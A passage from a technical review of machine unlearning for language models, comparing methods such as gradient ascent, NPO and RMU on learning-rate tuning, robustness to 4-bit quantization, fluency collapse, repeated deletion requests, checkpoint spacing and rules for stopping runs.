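| Weighted gradient ascent | 62 | 52 |

Tuned gradient difference beat NPO by a wide margin on one of the two benchmarks. Weighted ascent beat both methods on both benchmarks, which suggests that the choice of loss matters. Another experiment isolates the effect of the loss more directly. Yüce and colleagues labelled the tokens that held the facts to forget and trained the 1B model with different losses on those tokens. Plain gradient ascent scored 39.5, while a loss that shrinks as the token's probability falls scored 86.2 with the same labels.

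Tuning still changed the ranking of methods. RMU had done poorly in the tests by Wang, Han and colleagues. Yüce and colleagues tuned its learning rate, its target layer and how far it pushes the model's activations, and updated one weight matrix in each of three layers. RMU then reached an unlearning quality of 86 on the 8B model. Only their own method and one other scored higher, and the other produced highly repetitive text. A poor loss function limits what tuning can achieve, but a run without tuning is weak evidence of where that limit lies.

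A tuning score can also be misleading. Yüce and colleagues tested Dong and colleagues' variant of UNDIAL that trains only on nouns, using the 1B model. Its gap in extraction strength between retain and forget sets was 0.712, close to the best method's 0.717, but its unlearning quality was only 35, compared with 78 for that method. The variant had suppressed the exact wording much better than the underlying facts.

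### How far a good rate carries over

Yüce and colleagues also list the rates they chose, which makes it possible to see how well a rate transfers. In millionths ($10^{-6}$), they were:

| Method | TOFU, 1B Llama | TOFU, 8B Llama | RWKU, Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 19 | 19 | 1.2 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 16 | 16 | 1.5 |
| JensUn | 40 | 27 | 1.5 |
| NPO | 26 | 26 | 26 |
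| SimNPO | 21 | 29 | 21 |
| RMU | 49 | 221 | – |

(JensUn replaces the usual losses with bounded ones based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no reference model.)

Moving from 1B to 8B changed most of the best learning rates by less than a factor of 1.6, and several did not change. RMU was the exception, with a 4.5-fold increase. The agreement is somewhat overstated, because the search on the larger model had only five trials and the first used the smaller model's best rate. Even so, these results give no reason to expect the best rate to shift much with model size for losses that train all the weights, although Choi and colleagues name model scale as one of the things it depends on.

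Learning rates transferred much less well between benchmarks. Gradient difference needed a rate 16 times smaller on RWKU than on TOFU, although its loss weights were the same. Yüce and colleagues expected this, since the developers of JensUn had reported that such methods are stable on RWKU only at much smaller rates than on question-answer data. Guided by this expectation and by preliminary runs, they searched only $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ on RWKU for gradient difference and JensUn, so the search could not have returned the TOFU rate. It is credible that gradient difference needs a smaller rate on RWKU, but the factor of 16 is approximate.

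Several things differed between the two benchmarks, including the model family, the number of epochs and the learning rate's decay schedule. An unbounded loss cannot be the whole cause of the drop in learning rate between them, because JensUn's loss is bounded and its rate dropped just as much. Model family may play a part, because *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* found that 8B Qwen3 and Llama-3 models differed in how sensitive they were to settings. A published rate is a reasonable starting point for the same loss on the same benchmark, but a poor one for new data.

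### What a small rate costs

A low learning rate on the forget loss gives the retain term more steps to repair the damage to the model's utility. The repair is more complete, though still imperfect, and the run takes much longer to reach the same degree of forgetting. This complicates comparisons between methods, because with equal compute, a fast run may do damage that a slower run of the same method would have avoided. One alternative is to leave out the retain term, train with each method until utility has fallen by a small fixed amount, and compare how much the models have forgotten.

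The other problem appears after training, when model weights are rounded to 4 bits, as many people do to save memory. In 2024, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* found that this rounding can undo unlearning. At full precision, models trained with unlearning methods that protect utility retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, but this rose to 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Plain gradient ascent seemed to resist the effect, but only because it had already made the model useless.

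*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes the effect to the size of the updates. Rounding replaces each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values, so a change survives only if the weight then rounds to a different value. Benchmarks typically use learning rates of $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-7}$, which usually move weights by less than one 4-bit step.

If the largest weight in a group has magnitude 0.1, 4-bit rounding with eight intervals on each side of zero makes each interval 0.0125 wide. The earlier example of 62 steps at a constant $10^{-5}$ can move a weight by at most about 0.0006, a twentieth of that width. If weights are spread uniformly within their intervals, at most about 5% of them round to a new value. At 8 bits, an interval is about 0.0008 wide, and the rounded values of up to four fifths of the weights could change. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$,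 the same number of steps could change up to half of the rounded values even at 4 bits.

The number of weights that cross a rounding boundary doesn't show whether unlearning survives quantization, because each one that crosses jumps a whole interval, about twenty times the intended change. On average, the rounded weights still move by about the right amount, but with a lot of noise added. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) argues that this noise is the problem because the forgetting depends on sharp directions in the loss, where a little noise in the weights is enough to reverse it.

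Raising the learning rate is the obvious remedy, and according to *Downgrade to Upgrade*, the 2024 work had already seen it help. But it brings back the risk of broken text, so later papers look for other ways to make the change last. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) makes larger updates in a few layers, which moves more of the edited weights across a 4-bit boundary than small updates spread over the whole model. The low-rank paper trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. *Downgrade to Upgrade* changes the optimizer. With NPO on MUSE, ordinary Adam and a version that keeps only the sign of each update gave similar results at full precision, but the sign-only version retained more of its forgetting after rounding. According to the paper, coarse updates lead to solutions that are harder to disturb. The full-sized steps of sign-only updates may also help more weights cross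 a boundary.

A low rate can still be a reasonable choice, but a model unlearned this way can pass a test at full precision while its deployed 4-bit version retains the content.

### Running a sweep

A workable order, for AdamW and a loss that trains all the weights, is the following.

1. Fix the batch size, the number of steps and the schedule first, because changing any of them changes what a given rate does. A rate that climbs to a peak and then falls to zero in straight lines averages half its peak, so it can move the weights only half as far as a constant rate of the same size.
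2. Try $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. On Llama-2-7B this would have been enough to find the right power of ten. Methods that train only a few matrices may need more, as with RMU's $2.2\times10^{-4}$.
3. Search around the best of these in factors of about two. On RWKU, raising the rate for gradient difference from $1.2\times10^{-6}$ to $2.7\times10^{-6}$ lowered ROUGE on related facts to keep from 0.45 to 0.35, while ROUGE on the forget set only fell from 0.05 to 0.03. A grid in powers of ten would have missed this. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, extend the range.
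4. Tune the retain weight with similar spacing, then try the neighboring rates again. With AdamW only the ratio of the two loss weights matters much, so there is no need to search both.
5. Repeat the best few settings with different random seeds before treating a small difference as real.

For a large model, the first four steps can be done on a smaller one from the same family, followed by a few trials of the rate on the large model. Yüce and colleagues worked this way because a full search at 8B was too expensive, and one complete round of final judging cost about $180. They used a cheap score during the search, but once rejected its top-ranked run, on RWKU, because that run had forgotten too little. Ending training earlier can also limit a run, and in the KL experiments on the 5% and 10% tasks it helped more than any of the five rates did.

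The log should make it possible to tell a run that changed the model too little from one that broke it. Every few steps, it should record the forget and retain losses separately, the gradient norm before clipping, and the sum of the learning rates so far. At each saved checkpoint, it should record extraction strength on the forget and retain sets, a utility score, and the model's answers to a fixed sample of forget-set prompts, with their gibberish rating. If the model will run at 4 bits, the log should include the same measurements for the quantized copy.

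## How fast fluency falls as training goes on

### The TOFU trajectories

Zhang and colleagues tested their TOFU models throughout training, so their curves show how long each loss keeps helping. They unlearned Llama-2-7B-chat with AdamW for ten epochs and averaged every curve over five random seeds. The learning rate rose to $10^{-5}$ during the first epoch and then fell linearly. They tested the model after every step on the 1% task and after every epoch on the 5% and 10% tasks.

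On the 1% task, the forget quality of gradient ascent peaked at the sixth step, with or without a retain term, and then fell sharply. Six steps here is between three and six epochs, depending on how the program handles the partly filled batch. On the two larger tasks, forget quality rose at first in both cases but never passed 0.05, and then fell to almost zero. On the 5% task, plain gradient ascent soon reduced utility to zero. With NPO, forget quality rose over several epochs and then levelled off.

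The curves also show how far each model moved from the original, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions, which is zero when the two models agree. The divergence rose sharply under gradient ascent, and the model then produced gibberish. With NPO, the divergence grew slowly and levelled off. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger divergence on the forget set is not better. At a moderate, steady divergence, the model can still write normal sentences that contain wrong facts.

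NPO's plateau is partly due to the schedule. If the learning rate declined to zero, as is usual, the last three of the ten epochs contributed only a tenth of the run's total learning rate, so most curves would flatten towards the end. Gradient ascent collapsed on the same schedule, so the schedule does not explain the difference between the two losses. But NPO does not always level off, and it collapsed in the MUSE runs by Dong and colleagues.

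Testing once per epoch may also have missed the best models on the larger tasks, so gradient ascent may have done better between tests than the published peaks suggest. By the sixth step of the 1% run, the learning rates add up to about $4\times10^{-5}$. The 5% run reaches that total a step or two after its first epoch and doubles it by the end of the second. The 10% run passes it before its first epoch ends. However, a larger forget set may require the weights to change more, so its peak may come at a different total.

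### Fluency from epoch to epoch

Forget quality does not measure generated text. Dong and colleagues provide more direct evidence by generating text after runs of different lengths. Their model was GPT-Neo 125M, which is tiny by current standards, and the forget set contained passages it had memorized. The first column measures memorization of the forget set. The other scores come from the model's continuations of Wikipedia article openings, so they show damage outside the forget set.

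| | Extractable text | MAUVE | Repetition | Perplexity | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.202 | 0.718 | 0.035 | 17.2 | 0.503 |
| Gradient ascent, 1 epoch | 0.174 | 0.573 | 0.053 | 15.1 | 0.499 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 epochs | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.163 | 10.5 | 0.489 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 epochs | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.990 | 3.4 | 0.404 |
| NPO, 1 epoch | 0.114 | 0.685 | 0.077 | 26.5 | 0.515 |
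| NPO, 2 epochs | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.138 | 17.7 | 0.421 |

Under gradient ascent, fluency fell faster than memorization. After three epochs, nearly half of the extractable text could still be extracted, but MAUVE had fallen to a sixth of its original value. After five epochs, the model generated only "the the the".

In the first epoch, NPO removed over 40% of the extractable text with almost no drop in MAUVE, but the second epoch ruined the model. As on MUSE, the low $\beta$ and the apparent lack of a retain term make this close to the worst case for NPO. If the runs used all 15,000 passages in the dataset, with batches of 64, an epoch was about 234 steps, and the whole fall happened within that many steps.

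Perplexity would not have revealed the loss of fluency. Under gradient ascent it improved from 17.2 to 3.4 as the text became repetitive. After two epochs of NPO it was almost back to its original value, although MAUVE had collapsed. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports the same weakness when a newer model, OLMo2-13B, does the scoring. Among its sample texts, a repetitive passage and one with very simple vocabulary and sentence structure had the lowest perplexities.

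The average score on six multiple-choice tests also fell late, and was down by only 0.014 after three epochs of gradient ascent. Such tests typically compare the probabilities of a few fixed answers, without having the model generate text. The average also had little room to fall, since guessing would score about 0.39.

### Strength, forget-set size and the retain term

Forgetting can level off while the text keeps getting worse. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) shows this by varying the strength of unlearning instead of the number of steps. It adds a loss term that reshapes the model's internal representations, and runs a gibberish classifier on the answers to all 400 forget-set questions in TOFU. As the weight on that term rose, the forgetting score climbed quickly and then flattened. Coherence held up at low weights but declined at higher ones, and the damage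 was limited to the forget-set questions.

The size of the forget set matters too. *When Forgetting Builds Reliability* (2025) made a 7B Llama model that writes hardware code unlearn parts of its training data. Unlearning continued until a membership test, used to identify training data, did little better than chance. Before unlearning, the model's first attempt at a program worked 49% of the time.

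| Forget set | Epochs of gradient ascent | Membership score (0.5 is chance) | First attempts that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 0.52 | 40% |
| 20% | 4 | 0.53 | 26% |
| 30% | 4 | 0.54 | 3% |

The three models had forgotten about equally by this test, but the damage differed greatly. With equal batch sizes, the 30% run took only 50% more steps than the 20% run, yet the model went from impaired to useless between the two. The amount of data and the number of steps increased together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Code is also a strict test of fluency, since one misplaced symbol can break a program.

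A model can unlearn a large forget set and remain usable if the retain term is strong enough. When Zhang and colleagues raised the retain weight in NPO from 0 to 2 on TOFU's 10% task, both forget quality and utility improved. They suggest that the retain term preserves sentence patterns while the NPO term removes the facts, leaving a model roughly like the retrained one. Beyond a weight of 2, forget quality declined again. With retain weights of 5 and 12, they unlearned 50% and 90% of TOFU's authors, with forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55.

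### Repeated requests

A deployed model may receive one deletion request after another, and each round of unlearning starts from the weights produced by the previous round. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, removed ten books from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one per round, with one epoch each. After every round they tested the model's general ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades open-ended conversation on a ten-point scale.

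| After round | Gradient ascent, MMLU | Gradient ascent, MT-Bench | Gradient difference, MMLU | Gradient difference, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 8.18 | 0.66 | 8.18 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 8.17 | 0.65 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 8.17 | 0.65 | 8.06 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 7.80 | 0.65 | 7.97 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 7.98 | 0.66 | 8.03 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 7.57 | 0.64 | 4.94 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 7.66 | 0.62 | 4.55 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 7.43 | 0.61 | 4.48 |

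Both MMLU and the conversation test were needed to detect the failures of gradient difference and gradient ascent. Under gradient difference, conversation quality collapsed in the fifth round while MMLU hardly changed. Under gradient ascent, the model lost most of its MMLU score while conversation stayed fairly good. Its final MMLU score of 0.20 is below the 0.25 expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form.

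The version of gradient difference in this experiment also trained the model to continue passages from the book with unrelated text. Its retain term covered only other books, and no other part of the loss preserved the model's ability to converse, which may be why that ability declined.

Thorough forgetting does not explain the damage either. In round five, the overlap between the model's words and the book's (ROUGE-1) was 0.27 for the original model, 0.26 after gradient difference and 0.24 after gradient ascent. The original model scored 0.23 on books outside the forget set, so there was little overlap to remove.

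Mistral-7B degraded sooner. After two rounds of gradient ascent, its MT-Bench score had dropped from 7.5 to 4.0, and its ROUGE-1 score on books it was meant to retain had dropped from 0.25 to 0.03. MMLU stayed at 0.60 through round three, but every score, including MMLU, fell to zero in round four. With gradient difference, the model again held up until round five, when MT-Bench fell from 7.2 to 2.8 while MMLU did not change.

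Dou and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold after round five for Llama and after round three for Mistral. Llama's decline in fluency mostly slowed afterwards. Mistral's fluency still fell to zero under gradient ascent and collapsed under gradient difference after the cut, so a lower rate may not prevent collapse in a model that is already close to it.

These falls look abrupt partly because the tests were far apart. The fifth book was *Pride and Prejudice*, which has about 120,000 words. Split into pieces of 200 tokens and batches of two, it gives roughly 400 batches between one test and the next. Gradient difference broke both models on this book, so the text may have contributed.

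Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, used smaller requests. They split TOFU's 5% task into five requests of two authors each, the size of the 1% task, and measured the utility of a 1B Llama model after each one:

| | Before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
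| Gradient ascent with projection | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| NPO | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Training the model to answer "I don't know", which uses an ordinary, bounded loss, reduced utility most steeply. The low utility probably reflects refusals rather than broken text. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also answer common-sense questions with "I don't know", and a model that refuses nearly everything scores close to zero even if its English is fluent.

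The projection row helps explain why later requests cost so much. A layer with weights $W$ turns an input $x$ into $Wx$, so an update $\Delta W$ changes its output by $\Delta W x$. Belieni and colleagues store the main input directions of earlier forget sets and remove them from each new gradient $G$:

$$\tilde{G} = G\,(I-P),$$

where $P$ projects onto the stored directions. The new update then has almost no effect on how the layer responds to earlier forget-set text. At the first request there is nothing to protect, and the two versions of gradient ascent score about the same. The gap that opens afterwards suggests that ordinary runs keep pushing on content they have already removed.

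Part of the gap arises because the projected model also forgot less. Its final extraction strength on the forget sets was 0.07, compared with 0.03 without projection. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* controls for this by comparing runs with similar ROUGE on the forget set. Handling requests in sequence still reduced utility more than handling the same requests independently, and the loss grew with each request.

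Utility does not always fall steadily. On RWKU, gradient ascent left a 3B model with a utility of 0.48 after the third request, 0.004 after the fourth and 0.37 after the fifth. This was a single run, and one component near zero could explain the dip. Still, testing a model at only one point in training can give an unrepresentative result.

Damage can also stay hidden until the model is trained again. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined a variant of NPO designed to make the unlearned model less sensitive to small weight changes. After unlearning, the model scored 32.8 on questions about books it was meant to keep. When the researchers then fine-tuned it on a small part of the forget set, which should have restored knowledge, the score fell to 8.7 within 50 steps. They suspect that unlearning had left the retained knowledge so fragile that even a small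 update could destroy it.

### One epoch or several

If later updates cause most of the damage, a single pass over the forget set may be enough. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested this in *RepSelect* on five datasets and three models of 8 to 16 billion parameters. Before updating the weights, their method weakens the main directions of the forget-set gradient, which largely overlap with ordinary text. In early experiments, automated searches favored runs of one or two epochs. Longer runs suppressed the answers further, but an attacker who fine-tuned the model on similar material recovered more of them.

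They then reduced the run to one update. The program goes through the forget set once, adds up the gradients, and changes the weights only at the end. When run for several epochs with gradient ascent, the same method was unstable and damaged the model too much for the amount of forgetting it achieved. Replacing gradient ascent with the NPO loss made the longer run stable, but not consistently better than the single update.

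This result fits the explanation that gradient ascent pushes harder on forgotten tokens as training goes on. When the program computes every gradient at the original weights, that push cannot grow. The user can also rescale the stored update to test several strengths without training again, and so chooses a single scaling factor instead of a training step.

The result does not show that one epoch is enough for ordinary losses. Without the step that weakens shared directions, a single update of gradient ascent failed to unlearn while keeping predictions on Wikipedia text very close to the original. On TOFU, NPO needed several epochs to reach its plateau. Sondej and colleagues also did not measure fluency directly; they judged success by how little an attacker could recover within that limit on Wikipedia predictions.

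### How often to save a checkpoint

Checkpoints have to be saved at intervals shorter than the fall in fluency. In the gradient ascent run that Wang, Zhou and colleagues traced on TOFU's 5% task, where an epoch is about six steps, most of the damage occurred between steps 20 and 40. Saving once per epoch would capture three or four checkpoints during that fall. The 1B Llama model that Yin and colleagues followed broke down within about ten steps. With a fall that fast, saving once per epoch would capture one or two checkpoints on the 5% task, and possibly none on the 10% task, where an epoch takes 12 or 13 steps.

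For runs of this size, testing after every step is reasonable on the 1% task, and every two or three steps on the larger ones. For longer runs, the sum of the learning rates so far is a better unit for spacing tests than the epoch, which can be six steps or several hundred. Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern in when gradient ascent should stop, so a user cannot tell from published runs which steps to save.

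Saving everything quickly becomes expensive. An 8B model takes 16 GB at 16-bit precision, so 62 checkpoints fill about a terabyte. Low-rank adapters are far smaller, and anyone training them can afford to save every step. For full models there are two cheaper ways to cover the fall:

- **Save according to how far the model has moved.** Every few steps, measure the KL divergence from the original model on a fixed sample of ordinary text, and save a checkpoint whenever it has doubled. Going from 0.001 to 1 takes only ten doublings, and the checkpoints cluster where the model changes fastest. Sondej and colleagues used 128 Wikipedia passages for this measurement and found that the divergence rose almost steadily during unlearning, with less noise than the retain loss.
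- **Run twice.** Save sparsely the first time, find the interval in which the text breaks, and repeat that interval with dense saving. To continue exactly, the checkpoint must include Adam's running averages, which add about 64 GB for an 8B model at 32-bit precision, as well as the position in the data and the random seed.

KL divergence on ordinary text can stay low when the damage is confined to the forget set, so forget-set answers still need to be read. With repeated unlearning requests, the tests should continue within each round, and utility should be compared with that of the model before the first request. A 5% loss per round looks harmless next to the previous round, but it compounds to about 40% after ten rounds.

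## Rules for stopping a run in time

Gradient ascent often produces a usable model before further training breaks it, so whoever runs it has to decide when to stop. Zhang and colleagues write that the right moment varies from case to case and "does not follow a discernible pattern".

A stopping rule can only select from the models that a run produces, and sometimes none of them is good. Zhang and colleagues also unlearned 200 examples from a small classifier while trying to retain 1,000 others, at a learning rate that kept training stable for 2,000 steps. Within 1,200 steps, gradient ascent brought the classifier very close to the retrained model on the forget data (a KL divergence below 0.005), but the two grew further and further apart on the retain data. A rule that used only the forget data would not have detected this damage.

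### How much early stopping helps

Wang, Han and colleagues measured the benefit of early stopping for KL, the method they had also run at five learning rates. As before, they mixed each finished model with the original until it kept about 90% of its extraction strength on other data. They then measured the extraction strength that remained on the forget set, both for TOFU's original answers and for paraphrases of them. These are the results for Llama-2-7B. (In the paper's own table, "ES" stands for both extraction strength and early stopping.)

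| Task and wording | Standard run | Tuned learning rate | Tuned batch size | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, original | 0.0515 | 0.0428 | 0.0428 | 0.1029 |
| 1%, paraphrased | 0.0913 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0403 |
| 5%, original | 0.0953 | 0.0953 | 0.0590 | 0.0231 |
| 5%, paraphrased | 0.1516 | 0.0880 | 0.0604 | 0.0144 |
| 10%, original | 0.2791 | 0.2791 | 0.2287 | 0.2163 |
| 10%, paraphrased | 0.1236 | 0.1057 | 0.1071 | 0.1076 |

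Early stopping removed about three quarters of the original wording that remained after the standard run on the 5% task, and a little over a fifth on the 10% task. Tuning the learning rate hardly changed these scores, because the standard run already used the best of the five rates. Tuning made more difference to the scores on paraphrases.

On the 1% task, early stopping left twice as much of the original wording in place. But that model kept its full extraction strength on other data (0.83), while the standard run's fell to 0.73. Since the comparison allows a loss of about 10%, the shorter run could have continued. Results for the smaller Phi-1.5 were similar. Early stopping improved forgetting of the original wording on all three tasks, most on the 5% task (from 0.38 to 0.22). On the 10% task, however, the score for paraphrases got worse, from 0.09 to 0.14.

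Mixing the original weights back in had already undone part of the standard runs' overshoot before the test, but those runs still did worse on the larger tasks. For this method, stopping sooner therefore seems better than overshooting and then mixing. Wang, Han and colleagues show that a shorter run can be better, but they tuned the number of updates like any other setting and give no way to find the right length without trying several. They also did not test fluency, and a model that writes gibberish has an extraction strength near zero.

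### Thresholds on forgetting

The simplest rule ends the run once the model has forgotten enough. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) gives an early version, which counts a passage as forgotten when the model reproduces it no better than it reproduces, on average, passages it never saw.

Stopping once the model reproduces the forget set no better than unseen text gives a realistic target above zero and doesn't require a retrained model. The unseen text has to resemble the forget set, because a model can guess much of a formulaic passage without having read it. The rule sets only an upper limit on how well the model may reproduce the forget set, so a model that writes "the the the" also passes.

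*When Forgetting Builds Reliability* used a similar limit, based on a membership test. It stopped the run with the largest forget set only after the model had become useless for writing code.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* uses a fixed threshold instead. Its method, FOM-UL, ranks the model's layers by the size of the forget gradient divided by the size of the retain gradient, and trains only the few highest-ranked layers. It then prompts the model with the openings of forget-set documents and uses ROUGE to compare its continuations with the real ones. Unlearning ends if the score is below the threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 0.05. Otherwise, the program unlocks the next layer and trains for another round. It also measures utility, but whether it continues depends only on the forgetting score.

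A threshold of 0.05 is too low for most fluent text to reach. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU before it had learned any of the answers. Short refusals and gibberish can score below 0.05, but fluent wrong answers rarely do. In the paper's TOFU results, the version of FOM-UL with gradient ascent finished at about 0.30 on all three models, so a threshold of 0.05 cannot have ended those runs. The paper also allows a run to end when the forgetting score levels off or after a maximum number of epochs. One of these rules may have stopped the runs before the generated text broke down.

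The same paper defines a privacy score that could reveal a run that has gone too far. It starts from a membership test's AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random forget-set example as more likely training data than a random unseen one. The score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

If the AUC is 0.20 for the unlearned model and 0.60 for the retrained one, the score is −2. The forget set has become so improbable that it stands out again, and the paper interprets a strongly negative value as over-unlearning. Stopping the run when this score reaches zero would guard against both too little and too much unlearning, but it requires a retrained model. The score also measures only how probable the forget-set text is, so a value near zero would not prove that the model's own answers are coherent.

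### Conflict between the forget and retain gradients

*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping when no small step can improve forgetting by a chosen amount without harming the retain set. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the ordinary prediction loss on the forget and retain data, and $\varphi$ the angle between them. A small weight change $\Delta w$ changes the forget loss by about $g_f\cdot\Delta w$ and the retain loss by about $g_r\cdot\Delta w$. The paper's method, HAMU, requires each step to raise the forget loss by at least $Q$ and limits the step's length to $R$.

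When the angle is 90° or more, a step along $g_f$ raises the forget loss without raising the retain loss. When the angle is smaller, the same step harms both. The best harmless step is then at right angles to $g_r$, and it raises the forget loss by $R\|g_f\|\sin\varphi$. The run should stop when even this is too little:

$$Q > R\,\|g_f\|\sin\varphi.$$

For angles below 90°, this is equivalent to the paper's own condition, which simplifies to

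$$g_r\cdot g_f > \|g_r\|\,\sqrt{\|g_f\|^2 - (Q/R)^2}.$$

The dot product on the left is the gradient effect that Wang, Zhou and colleagues traced for gradient ascent, with the sign reversed.

By default, Chen and colleagues cap the length of each gradient at 1, set $R$ to the learning rate times $\|g_r\|$, and set $Q$ to half the learning rate. If both gradients are at the cap, the run stops when the angle between them falls below 30°. If both have length 0.8, it stops when the angle falls below 51°. Shrinking gradients can therefore stop a run even if their directions stay the same.

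The evidence that this condition ends a run at the right time comes from an experiment on images. Chen and colleagues had a model unlearn part of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, over 25 epochs. The two gradients became more aligned during the run, and the condition took effect once the gains began to reverse, in one case slightly after that point. Chen and colleagues attribute the delay to the linear approximation and suggest stopping a little before the threshold is reached.

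Their runs on Llama-2-7B used other stopping rules. A run ended if no step of length $R$ could raise the forget loss by $Q$, even ignoring the retain set. Both losses started near 0.3, and a run also ended if the forget loss fell below 0.1, a sign that the model was learning the content better, or if the retain loss rose above 0.4. A rise from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the typical probability of a correct retain-set token from 0.74 to 0.67.

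A limit on the rise in retain loss may be more useful in practice than the gradient condition. In a separate comparison over three epochs, the gradient difference method raised the retain loss by 1.45, so a limit of 0.4 would have ended that run much earlier. Training with an ordinary retain term already computes this loss.

Neither the gradient condition nor the limit on the retain loss would detect damage that affects only the forget-set answers. If training can turn those answers into gibberish without harming performance on the retain set, the two gradients do not conflict and the run continues. HAMU chooses its steps to find directions without such a conflict. Chen and colleagues report losses, token accuracy, utility and a membership test for their language models, but none of these measures whether the generated text is coherent.

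The gradient condition is also hard to apply in practice. Both gradients come from small batches, so a chance fluctuation can end a run too soon. Chen and colleagues suggest using a moving average, or stopping only after the condition has held several times. They also sum over all layers when computing the condition, because the gradients conflict in some layers long before others. The condition is only a rough guide with AdamW, because its steps differ in length and direction from those of plain gradient descent.

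### Convergence of several scores

A model that has unlearned a fact may still need to use it, for instance when a user pastes their own records into the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this by asking each forget-set question twice, once on its own and once with the correct answer in the prompt. Another language model marks each reply 1 if it contains the essential facts and 0 otherwise. Its marks matched a human's on 97.5% of 120 sampled replies.

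They unlearned TOFU's 5% task from Gemma-2B and Qwen3-8B over 20 epochs and reported the earliest epoch at which each run had converged. Their criterion works in two stages:

1. Find the first epoch at which the score without help is within 0.01 of its lowest value in the run.
2. From there, find the first epoch at which the score with help and model utility are also within 0.01 of their best values.

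Nobody knows a run's best values until it is over, so this criterion chooses a checkpoint afterwards and saves no training.

The score with help is closer to a fluency test than the measures the other rules use. The model often only has to repeat part of the prompt, so a failure suggests that it can no longer read the prompt or write a sentence. But the criterion compares each run with its own best score, which is very low when a run breaks completely. RMU on Gemma counted as converged even though its score with help was 0.00. Its utility of 0.60 was the highest of the three methods compared in this test. In one published example, the prompt stated that an author grew up in Karachi, and the RMU model answered by repeating the letters "sb".

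The score without help does not reveal the problem either. Peng and colleagues print two answers from RMU on Gemma to a question about the name of an author born in Kuwait City. One is a fluent sentence with a wrong name, which is what a well-unlearned model should write. The other is a string of word fragments, which is degeneration. The two answers presumably come from different checkpoints or settings. Both would score 0 because both are wrong.

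### A target taken from the retrained model

A stopping rule could also use the retrained model as a target. Yin and colleagues measure the margin of the correct token, which is the log of its probability minus the log of its strongest rival's probability. The margin is 0.69 if the correct token has probability 0.50 and its rival 0.25, and −4.1 if they have 0.01 and 0.60. As before, they take the margin at the most uncertain position in each forget-set answer and average over the set. The run could end when this average falls to the retrained model's level.

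With existing methods, the rule would fail in two ways. In 41 of the 42 cases described earlier, the margin never fell far enough to end the run. Yin and colleagues argue that longer training would not help, because the retain term keeps the margin too high even once the run settles. The exception was the collapsed 8B model, whose margin was only about 0.5 below the retrained model's. Even a rule that limited how far the margin could be above or below the retrained model's might accept it. Yin and colleagues do not count this as success, because the model reached that margin by collapsing.

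The margin does not show when generated text is breaking down, because it is computed without generating any. The program gives the model the correct beginning of the answer and measures the margin at one position. A model that no longer favors the right word there may favor a plausible wrong word or nonsense, and the margin does not distinguish between the two.

Yin and colleagues also built the target into a loss, which they add in a short extra round of training. For a margin $m$ and a target $m^*$, the loss on each token is

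$$\frac{1}{k}\log\left(1+e^{k(m-m^*)}\right),$$

where $k$ sets how sharply it bends. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $1/(1+e^{-k(m-m^*)})$. This is close to 1 far above the target and close to 0 far below it, but exactly one half at the target itself. The loss therefore keeps pushing after the margin has reached the target, and the original method's forget loss keeps running as well.

On the 10% task with the 1B model, the overshoot left the average margin 30.8 below the retrained model's. Relative to its rival, the correct token was more than a trillion times less likely than in the retrained model. The extra training made forgotten content harder to recover. After an attacker fine-tuned the models on 20 forget-set examples, average ROUGE on the rest of the set was 0.18 instead of 0.41. The main drawback was lower utility on the retain side. Runs that use a loss with a target therefore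 still need a stopping rule.

Anyone who uses the margin as a signal should measure it on questions that the run does not train on. Wang, Han and colleagues compared original and paraphrased answers, and their results show that a run can suppress one wording much better than another.

### What each rule needs

| Rule | Data besides the forget set | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Level of unseen text | Similar text that the model never saw | Scoring both sets at each check |
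| Fixed memorization threshold | None for the decision itself | Generating continuations at each check; in FOM-UL, another round of training after each failure |
| Privacy score at zero | Unseen text and a retrained model | Scoring the forget set and the unseen text at each check |
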